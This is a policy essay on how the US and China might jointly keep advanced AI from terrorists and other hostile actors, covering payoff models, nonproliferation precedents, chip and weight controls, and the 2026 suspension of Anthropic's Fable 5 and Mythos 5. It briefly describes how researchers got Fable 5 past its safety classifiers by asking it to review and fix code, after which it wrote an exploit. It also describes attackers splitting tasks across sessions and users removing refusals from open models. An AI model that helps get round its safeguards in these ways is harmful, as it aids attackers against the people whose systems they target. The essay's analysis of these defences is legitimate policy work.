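In the stag hunt, A's choice depends on p, its estimate of the probability that B will restrain. Restraint is better by n − 1 if B restrains and by n − 2 (a negative number) if B races. The average advantage is

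p(n − 1) + (1 − p)(n − 2) = n − 2 + p,

so A should hold back when p is above 2 − n. If n is 1.2, A must be more than 80 percent sure of B. If n is 1.8, 20 percent is enough. A greater danger from hostile actors can thus make up for a lack of trust.

A smaller danger may make the race worse for both states without stopping it. B's leaks harm A whatever A does, so that harm doesn't affect A's choice, and A ignores the harm its own leaks do to B. In the first row of the table, both states race and end with 1.5 each, compared with 2 if there were no hostile actors and no protection to gain.

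The model also assumes that a second racer adds as much harm as the first. But a terrorist who already has a good AI model from B gains little from a similar one built by A. In the extreme case, A's leaks add no harm once B is racing, and mutual racing is worth 2 − h + d. If B races, A then does better by racing than by showing restraint, by a margin of 2 + d, however large h is. In that case, fear of terrorists could still produce a stag hunt, but it could never make restraint the better choice against a rival that races.

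### What changes the numbers

The harm h rises with the chance that a model leaks, how much it helps hostile actors, the number of people willing to misuse it and the damage they can do. It is lower if hostile actors would soon have got an equally good model elsewhere. The protection d depends on how quickly defenders get the newest model and install the fixes it suggests.

Better laboratory security lowers h, which can lead states that were holding back to race. Suppose it cuts h from 2 to 1.2 while d stays at 0.5, so n falls from 1.5 to 0.7. Two states that had been holding back, with 3 each, would now both prefer to race and would end with 0.1 each. If they had already been racing, they would gain, going from −1.5 to 0.1. Security is still worth having, but it can't replace an agreement and may make one harder to keep.

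Governments can also lower d by making protection available without a race. Brundage and Werner want the US government to pay for large-scale repairs to open-source software, which would protect other countries too. If existing models can make most of those repairs, a newer one adds less protection.

The costs may also differ between the two states. Suppose h is 2 for A but only 1 for B, because B is harder to attack, and d is 0.5 for both. B's net cost is 0.5, so it races whatever A does. A would prefer mutual restraint, but it knows B will race, so it races too.

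If h were 3 for A, A would hold back even if B raced, and the payoffs would be −3 for A and 3.5 for B. Persuading B to hold back too would raise A's payoff by 6 and lower B's by only 0.5. A could offer B something in return, such as access to chips or help with its defences. Unequal exposure therefore need not rule out a deal, but it lets the less exposed state ask for concessions and gives it a reason to understate how much it fears the threat.

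Restraint may also mean giving up more than the model assumes. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that building fewer missiles frees money for housing or health care, whereas giving up advanced AI means losing cures, inventions and wealth. If those losses reduced the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 2, restraint would be the better response to a restrained rival only when n was above 2.

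Goldstein and Salib instead propose that the two countries run the world's best AI laboratory together, so that neither could fall behind. This would weaken the motive to race but do less to keep advanced AI from hostile actors, because more people would have access to the most capable models and each country would have its own version to guard.

Both states could also keep developing AI and restrict only what they publish or sell to unknown customers. This is closer to what Zheng has in mind, and both states would give up less than if they halted development.

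### *Superintelligence Strategy*

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known plan for combining rivalry with such restrictions. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded a company that supplies training data. They doubt that states will hold back voluntarily, because militaries want the hacking abilities that a moratorium would forbid and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

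"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for example by tampering with its training or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In the payoff model, the threat of sabotage lowers the payoff of 4 that a state can hope for by racing alone.

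Terrorists are less predictable than governments, so Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to limit what they can obtain. Their plan has three parts:

- **Chips.** Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, recording each sale and resale and inspecting the sites that hold them. The chips themselves could check their location and shut down if someone moved them without permission.
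- **Weights and research.** Companies would protect these from well-funded terrorist groups and from their own employees. Governments would agree that nobody may publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.
- **Use of the models.** Companies would build in refusals and filters, and would check the identity of customers who need access to dangerous biology. Governments would test the safeguards.

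The plan relies on China's self-interest to gain its cooperation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons, because unsecured weapons threatened everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think Washington has the same reason to urge China to guard its AI chips.

They do not try to make American laboratories secure against Chinese intelligence. Doing so could take years and look like preparation for a bid for dominance. It could also drive away researchers, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They consider public release more dangerous than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than governments to make biological weapons.

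A stolen copy is more dangerous than this compromise allows for. Once a rival's spies have a model's weights, the copy is only as secure as the rival's own systems, and even the NSA failed to keep its hacking tools from leaking.

The chip controls are meant to keep chips from both rogue actors and China, and the two purposes are hard to separate. Hendrycks and colleagues use "rogue actors" to mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, but their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that sends chips on to China. Chinese officials would have reason to suspect that a system for tracking chips was mainly a way to enforce American export controls.

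Chips are also a weaker barrier against terrorists than uranium is. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its test results as evidence that computing power largely determines what AI can do. But a group that downloads a finished model does not have to train one, so chip controls would do more to stop a small state from training its own model than to stop such a group.

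The plan's reliance on sabotage could undermine its restrictions on terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to expand their ability to launch cyberattacks on AI projects, and note that an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most companies. Governments would have to keep such flaws secret, and the tools that exploit them could leak, as EternalBlue did.

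Sabotage also carries a risk of war. Goldstein and Salib call it "hotly contested" whether a state that is behind in AI could disable the leading state's AI without starting one. Training runs often fail without interference, which makes sabotage easier to hide but could also lead a government to blame its rival for an accidental failure or a third party's attack.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

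The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is the strongest evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate against third parties. It recognises five nuclear powers. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and gain easier access to civilian nuclear technology.

Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the nonproliferation treaty worked because most states complied willingly and the United States and the Soviet Union coerced the few that did not. Coercion was practical only because so few states needed it. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private and to other states' disadvantage. Working together let the superpowers share the burden of coercion and kept either from exploiting the other's restraint.

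The United States and the Soviet Union were slow to agree on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons because, until well into the 1960s, each saw advantages in letting some of its clients have them. Coe and Vaynman think both changed their minds because of trouble with newly nuclear allies, France for the United States and China for the Soviet Union.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of scholars' reviews. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the superpowers' ability, by then, to destroy each other. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, whereas a West German one could lead to a third world war. Moscow did not criticise India's first nuclear test in 1974.

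On either account, the superpowers cooperated once they saw a specific danger to themselves, and they made exceptions when other interests mattered more. A general wish to stop proliferation was not enough. This suggests that Washington and Beijing will agree most readily on measures against AI uses that both fear, and that a general promise to keep AI from "malicious actors" will achieve little.

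The treaty probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, although many more could have built the bomb. The powers' cooperation has since weakened. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* reports that Russia and China used to support sanctions over the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes but now block them. Russia relies on arms from Iran and North Korea for its war in Ukraine. The United States also damaged trust by leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and bombing Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

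Frontier AI development resembles the nuclear case in one useful way, since only a few companies are involved and most of them answer to the US or Chinese government. But the number of holdouts in AI is neither small nor stable. A nuclear programme takes years and needs large plants, while open-weight developers have been catching up with frontier models in about four months. An agreement between the two governments would soon have to cover developers in other countries, and it would not affect models people had already downloaded.

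### Resolution 1540

The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds states and contains little about terrorists. To address that gap, the UN Security Council, including the United States, Russia and China, unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. The resolution bars all states from giving any support to non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also outlaw such attempts, keep account of the relevant materials, guard them, and control their export.

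The main achievement of the 2004 resolution is legal, since a government can no longer argue that it never joined the relevant treaty or that a private trader on its territory was not its responsibility. A committee collects reports on what states have done and helps match those that need assistance with those that offer it, but it cannot punish a state that does too little. It is hard to know how many attacks the resolution has prevented, because terrorists rarely succeeded with such weapons even before 2004.

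The resolution's ban on "any form of support" probably already covers a government that knowingly gives a terrorist group AI help with a biological weapon. The resolution does not cover AI-enabled attacks on computer networks. Zheng proposes that the United Nations clarify states' duties to prevent the misuse and spread of AI, which would extend the same approach.

Governments would have to agree on what to control before they could write such a duty. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and export officials have lists of dangerous chemicals and pathogens. But governments have no agreed test for when an AI model becomes dangerous, and they cannot count the copies of a model file. They could more realistically require companies to check their customers and test models before release.

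### Locks for nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes how the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Specialists from the two countries already knew each other, which made the exchange easier.

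The United States did not share these locks with China or Pakistan, partly because it lacked such contacts. US officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch once it had better control over them. A safety device can increase overall risk if it makes its owner less cautious.

A further problem is that many AI safety methods also make models more capable. A test of how well a model can attack networks can also be used to train it to attack them, and research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs. Locks on nuclear warheads, by contrast, do not make the weapons more powerful. RAND therefore recommends that the two countries start with less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States could also learn from this exchange, since all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form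 of incident reporting when RAND published its commentary in January 2025.

Contacts between specialists need political support to survive. In 2016 the United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing. According to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, rivalry has since derailed official cooperation there, although specialists from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. Both governments have strong reasons to keep nuclear material from terrorists. If rivalry can halt official work on that problem, a shared interest in safer AI may not be enough to sustain cooperation either.

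### Free-riding and useful enemies

A government that restrains its companies bears the cost, while other countries share the benefit. Suppose a programme to find and share information about attackers costs the state that runs it 1 and is worth 0.8 to each of two states. Neither state will set one up alone. If both do, each gains 0.6 after costs, but either could gain 0.8 by leaving the work to the other. The two states can solve this by each agreeing to contribute only if the other does.

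If attackers use the least guarded model, a state with weak safeguards gets no protection from its rival's strict ones. This safety arbitrage makes free-riding on safeguards harder, so free-riding is a greater problem for threat information and software repairs, which help everyone. Neither state gains much by tightening its safeguards first, however.

Commercial competition can still weaken safeguards. Gibbons (2021) found little evidence that Russia and China press the countries that buy their nuclear technology to accept the strictest safeguards. Egypt arranged for both to help with a reactor while refusing the additional inspections that many other countries accept. An AI company could likewise attract foreign customers by vetting them less strictly, and its government might welcome the exports.

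Countries outside the two powers also have to see a benefit. Qi Haotian notes that many developing countries are more exposed to AI-enabled crime and less able to respond, and he warns that broad restrictions could widen the technology gap between them and richer countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered its members civilian nuclear technology, and an AI agreement would probably have to offer access to useful models and help with defence, or other countries would have little reason to enforce it.

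The hardest cases involve governments that benefit from hostile groups. Iran arms the Houthis and Hezbollah, and the United States armed the Afghan rebels in the 1980s. A state that expects a group to attack only its rival may count some of the damage as a gain. In the model, this lowers h for that state and can turn a stag hunt back into a race. Mistaken beliefs can have the same effect. An official who thinks, as Bessent claimed, that every AI-based attack comes from Chinese models will see little harm in American racing.

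Governments also want some of the dangerous capabilities for themselves. Werbach thinks neither power is likely to give up using AI to find unknown software flaws or recruit spies. That makes restraint least likely with cyberattacks, where a government can choose its target and deny responsibility. Restraint is more likely with contagious biological weapons, because a government that helped a group build one could not keep the disease out of its own country.

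## Controls on access, and defences that assume access

A government that cannot persuade its rival to hold back can still make powerful models harder for hostile actors to reach. It can have companies check their customers, delay a model's release to the public or restrict the chips that run it. It can also assume that attackers will eventually get the model, and use the time until then to repair software and prepare for outbreaks of disease. How much it should rely on each approach depends on how long the controls keep attackers out and how fast defenders work.

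### Checking users and their requests

An identity check deters people who fear being identified, and it gives the police a suspect if someone misuses the model. It does not stop someone with a stolen key, and a reseller can pass the check and then sell access to others. Companies may also know little about their existing customers. When the US government ordered Anthropic to shut foreign nationals out of two models in June 2026, the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

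Monitoring examines requests instead of the people making them. Claude Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block those that look like part of a cyberattack. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the classifiers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

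False alarms are a major drawback of filtering requests because attackers are rare. If one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99 percent of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest, it blocks about 1,000 innocent requests for every malicious one. Many of these innocent requests come from defenders, because finding a flaw takes the same work whether the finder wants to fix it or exploit it.

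Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a model helping to write a persuasive email lacks the context to determine whether the email is marketing or fraud. An email provider's filter is better able to stop the fraud because it can also check the sender and the links. Attackers can give a model even less context by dividing a task among several sessions, as the rocket builders in Yemen did.

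### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In a staged release, defenders get a model before the public does. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not intend to make the model generally available, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could search their own systems and other important software for flaws. By June, about 200 organisations, including the US government, had access, and Anthropic said the model had uncovered thousands of flaws, NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) reports. The organisations came from more than 15 countries and included health, communications, power and water services, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

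An engineer still has to confirm each flaw and write a patch. Attackers can then compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw that was fixed, which remains in every machine that has not installed the update. A programme that finds thousands of flaws therefore protects organisations that update quickly but can put slower ones in more danger.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released two versions of a successor model. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went to the public. If Fable 5's safeguards hold, defenders' head start over attackers should last longer than nine weeks. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated, attackers could expect to download an equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November.

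Firefox's record month of security repairs is the best evidence that defenders can make good use of a staged release. The number of flaws found is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how many the software's owners repaired. Staged release also failed to keep all outsiders out on the first day, when some got in using a contractor's credentials.

An executive order of 2 June asks companies to give the US government access to models with advanced cyber abilities up to 30 days before other partners receive them (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*). Compliance is voluntary.

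### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The government intervened three days after Fable 5 became public. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos, but major questions remain*.

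On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

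The official ground was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews. Sen. Wyden's office describes military intelligence as a narrow legal category, which excludes civilian agencies such as China's Ministry of State Security. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that officials had described the Amazon finding only verbally. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a program's code and fix any flaws.

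Anthropic then repeated the work with other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all those it tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose Kimi models are open-weight. If Anthropic is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability that anyone could get by downloading a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

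The government lifted the restrictions in stages:

- **26 June:** It allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed a licence, 18 days after imposing the requirement, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned worldwide, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, including for its foreign Glasswing partners.

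Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

The order was the first known American use of export controls of its kind, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, called it a "significant new application" of those powers. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

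Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that recalling models over such narrow findings would stop almost all new releases. The two sides were already in court over a separate dispute, in which the government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on limits to military uses of its models. That dispute gives some reason to question the government's motive, but Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks officials simply reacted hastily to the reported bypass with the only tool they had.

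A common scale for judging such findings might make future decisions less arbitrary. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on what it adds if weaker models can do the same. It might score high on how easily others could find it, since asking a programming model to fix code is an obvious thing to try. Its overall rating would depend on how the companies combine the four scores.

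### The effect on allies

The order treated America's allies like its adversaries. A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. A few days after the order, leaders at a G7 summit in France discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Reiners wrote in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since then.

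He also writes that when the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a supply chain for AI without China, it obtained informal assurances that it would not have to copy American chip export controls. Its negotiator's main request was for guaranteed access to American chips and models, which the EU did not get. The EU and Canada are now looking at alternatives together.

European researchers disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should instead secure access through contracts backed by credible trade threats. Many businesses still choose the best-performing service over a European one, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*.

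Reiners considers the fear of an American "kill switch" overblown, because Washington could pressure allies in ways that do less damage to its own companies. But hospitals and banks have to plan for a sudden loss of service, whatever the cause. If they turn to Chinese open-weight models, the order will have helped the developers it was partly meant to guard against.

### Guarding the weights

Customer checks and staged release are of little use if someone steals the model. Stronger protection of the weights can stop criminal groups from stealing them and make theft harder for foreign intelligence services. It can't prevent misuse by paying customers, and it does little against distillation.

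Protection also slows a company's own researchers, who have to work through restricted interfaces. The June order showed how disruptive an extreme version could be, since it barred foreign employees from the company's newest models. Excluding foreign staff leaves fewer possible spies, but it also removes expertise from laboratories where, as Hendrycks and colleagues noted, many researchers are Chinese nationals. Some of them might then join a Chinese competitor.

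The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced an export control on advanced model weights in January 2025. The United States never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The repeal mainly affects where American companies may keep copies of their own models. It makes no difference to theft, because thieves would ignore a licensing requirement.

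### Chips and rented computing power

The same November rule closed a gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could rent them in other countries' data centres. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applies worldwide and covers access through intermediaries. It also covers chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts serving such a customer.

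The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one.

A rough calculation shows what the threshold still permits. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. With 750 chips, this gives

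750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. At this rate, training it would take around two years. Under the rule, a Chinese company can therefore run and adjust existing models abroad, but cannot train a frontier model there within a useful time.

A terrorist cell or criminal gang can run even a large downloaded model on one or two servers with eight chips each, which is far below the threshold. The rule also applies only to companies based in particular countries, so it would not cover a gang in Europe. It restrains a rival government's industry much more than it does non-state actors.

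Enforcement relies on suppliers and data centres checking who owns their customers. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Existing arrangements have 90 days to comply.

The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where advanced chips need a licence, because officials think buyers there are especially likely to pass them on. The requirement previously covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that American-owned recipients in the five countries are exempt if the transactions are reported.

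The evidence shows that chip smuggling happens, but not how much. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The *Congressional letter on Nvidia AI chips* from Rep. Amo's office cites both the estimate and the case. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), House Democrats are also asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore case involving Nvidia chips, but that investigation is still open and does not prove smuggling.

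The controls were working fairly well if the true figure is near the bottom of the CNAS range, but if it is near the top, they were failing, and renting was only one of the ways around them. American policy has also been inconsistent. In 2025 the Trump administration loosened controls on direct sales of Nvidia chips to China, arguing that a ban would give the market to the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. The new rule risks a similar effect in Southeast Asia, and Holland & Knight expect it to disrupt some chip designers in Israel, an American ally.

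### The argument over open weights

The only way to control access to an open-weight model is to prevent its publication.

Supporters of open release point out that outsiders can study an open model, as Elbaum and Panter did with Mistral-7B, and repeat one another's experiments on it. Defenders can also use open models for work that closed services refuse, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its break-in. Competition is another benefit. Reiners writes that China's Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models perform comparably to American ones and are much cheaper to run.

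The June suspension strengthened the case for independence, because a European company running a downloaded model would have kept working throughout. But the company may still depend on a Chinese developer to release a better model next year. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned in The Decoder that nobody should count on companies continuing to publish weights.

Users can remove the refusals from an openly released model, and nobody can recall it. The case for limits starts from these facts, which supporters of open release seldom dispute. People disagree more about marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what attackers could already do with the internet, older models and accounts on closed services.

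The Commerce Department's NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open-weight models, and recommended that the government watch for signs of danger. That judgement concerned much weaker models. Anthropic's warning that Mythos 5 could help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards is a reason to revisit it, because an open-weight model of equal ability would be available without safeguards.

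Most of the harm comes from the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level. If American and Chinese developers would both publish such a model after four months, an American ban alone would not delay the harm and would give up the benefits of American open models. A ban that also covered Chinese developers could delay it by months, until someone in a third country caught up.

Developers may be able to reduce the danger without keeping the whole model closed. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from models' training data. The resulting models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But the models were small, and they could still use dangerous information that a user included in the question. The method also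 suits biology better than cyberattacks, because few customers need help with pathogens, while many want help with programming.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who gets biological advice from a model still needs biological material. Companies make DNA from sequences that customers send, and careful companies compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for. This screening works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, a stolen one or no model at all.

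Screening of DNA orders fails if the supplier doesn't check the order or the customer disguises it. In a test that became public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. AI can help customers disguise orders. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins and found that screening programs missed many of the new versions. After an update, the programs caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

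Screening takes some staff time and delays a few legitimate orders. Its weakness is uneven coverage, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed to require recipients of federal research money to buy from suppliers that screen, but this would not apply to terrorists without federal funding. Requiring every supplier to screen would close that gap within one country, though buyers could still order from abroad.

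### Using the delay

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks it is a mistake to rely on keeping dangerous abilities from spreading. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly after the first company does so. Controls that once covered a few laboratories would soon have to cover thousands of organisations and eventually individuals, which would require intrusive surveillance. She proposes using the period before an ability becomes widespread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it.

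Narayanan and Kapoor also object to nonproliferation, because it makes society depend on a few companies and safeguards. If one fails, the damage may be widespread. They prefer resilience, with many separate defences that each catch some attacks. They add that automated tools for finding software flaws have tended to favour defenders, who can run them before releasing a program.

Supporters of controls can reply that the buffer may be too short. Suppose an ability takes four months to reach attackers, and controls could add three more. A browser maker that needs one month to protect its users is safe either way. A water company that needs six months would be exposed for two months without the controls, but not at all with them. A hospital that needs 18 months would be exposed for 14 months without them and 11 with them. The extra delay helps the water company most, but only if it starts work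 at once.

Whether defenders gain as both sides get better tools is the subject of Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They argue that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers often benefit at first and defenders later. A simplified version for software shows why. Let p be the probability that each side finds a given flaw, independently of the other, and u the share of users who install the patch if defenders find it. The probability that attackers can use the flaw against a randomly chosen computer is

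p × (1 − u × p).

| Probability that each side finds the flaw | All users install patches | 70 percent do | 40 percent do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| 90% | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| 100% | 0% | 30% | 60% |

If everyone installs patches, the danger peaks when each side finds half the flaws, then falls to zero as both find the rest. If 70 percent install them, the danger reaches about 36 percent at its peak and barely declines after that. If fewer than half do, better tools on both sides always help the attacker. A government with money for cyber defence might therefore gain more from replacing old computers in hospitals than from finding more flaws. Staged release also helps defenders, by letting them search with a stronger model than attackers have.

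The formula depends on defenders being able to repair what they find, which is much harder in biology. People can't be patched as software can, and the first coronavirus vaccine took almost a year from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation in late 2020, longer than the four-month lag of open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal to ban publication of models with an expert virologist's skills makes most sense as a response to this difference.

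Some defences against biological attack don't require knowing the pathogen in advance. Governments can stockpile good masks, improve ventilation in public buildings and look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage. These measures also help against natural epidemics, so they are useful even if no terrorist ever attacks. But they take years to put in place, so controls on AI models' biological abilities are easier to justify than general controls on their programming skill. Defenders against cyberattacks have faster remedies and a greater need for the same models.

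### Concentration of power and poorer countries

Every access control gives somebody the power to decide who gets access. Anthropic chose the Glasswing members, and one government department shut foreigners out without consulting other departments. These decisions may have been reasonable, but the people they affected had no right of appeal, and many had no vote in the country concerned.

Countries without large AI industries have the least influence. Organisations in more than 15 countries received Mythos before June, but those in most of the world's roughly 190 countries did not. Dada's *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot* reports that the United States hosts more than 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and Europe 5 percent, which leaves at most a fifth for China and all other countries. Under the November rule, a Brazilian company needs a licence for chips that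 an American-owned data centre in the same city can receive without one.

Dada proposes that middle powers bargain together. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea makes memory for those chips, and Canada and Norway have plentiful energy. Most poor countries control nothing comparable, so they would depend on others to include them.

Unrestricted release would give these countries the models, but not the engineers to repair their systems or the money to replace old computers. They would often be in the right-hand column of the table above, where better tools for everyone make things worse. Giving their banks, hospitals and power companies early access and help installing patches would answer more of the objection than access alone. It would also protect richer countries, because self-spreading malware such as WannaCry can use unpatched machines anywhere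 to reach others.

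## What the United States and China have agreed

Controls on access work better if both governments apply them. The protocol on non-state actors that Bessent announced in May 2026 would have been a step toward that, but both governments have since confirmed only a general dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their published wording on these commitments does not mention non-state actors.

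### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and announced no shared project or rules, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts. Each government published its own account of the meeting. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on chips.

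The two sides also approached the meeting differently. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, with support from technical agencies. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included senior officials working on AI safety. Geopolitechs concludes that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady relations, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. If so, China could be content with a friendly meeting that led to no technical work.

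Six months later, Biden and Xi reached the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons. But after Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in resuming the AI talks, and the two governments mostly argued about chips.

Alarm over Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 probably helped revive the subject. In his interview during the Beijing summit in May, Bessent called Mythos a "step function jump", a sudden leap in ability, and said he expected similar leaps from OpenAI and Google. In the same answer, he said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

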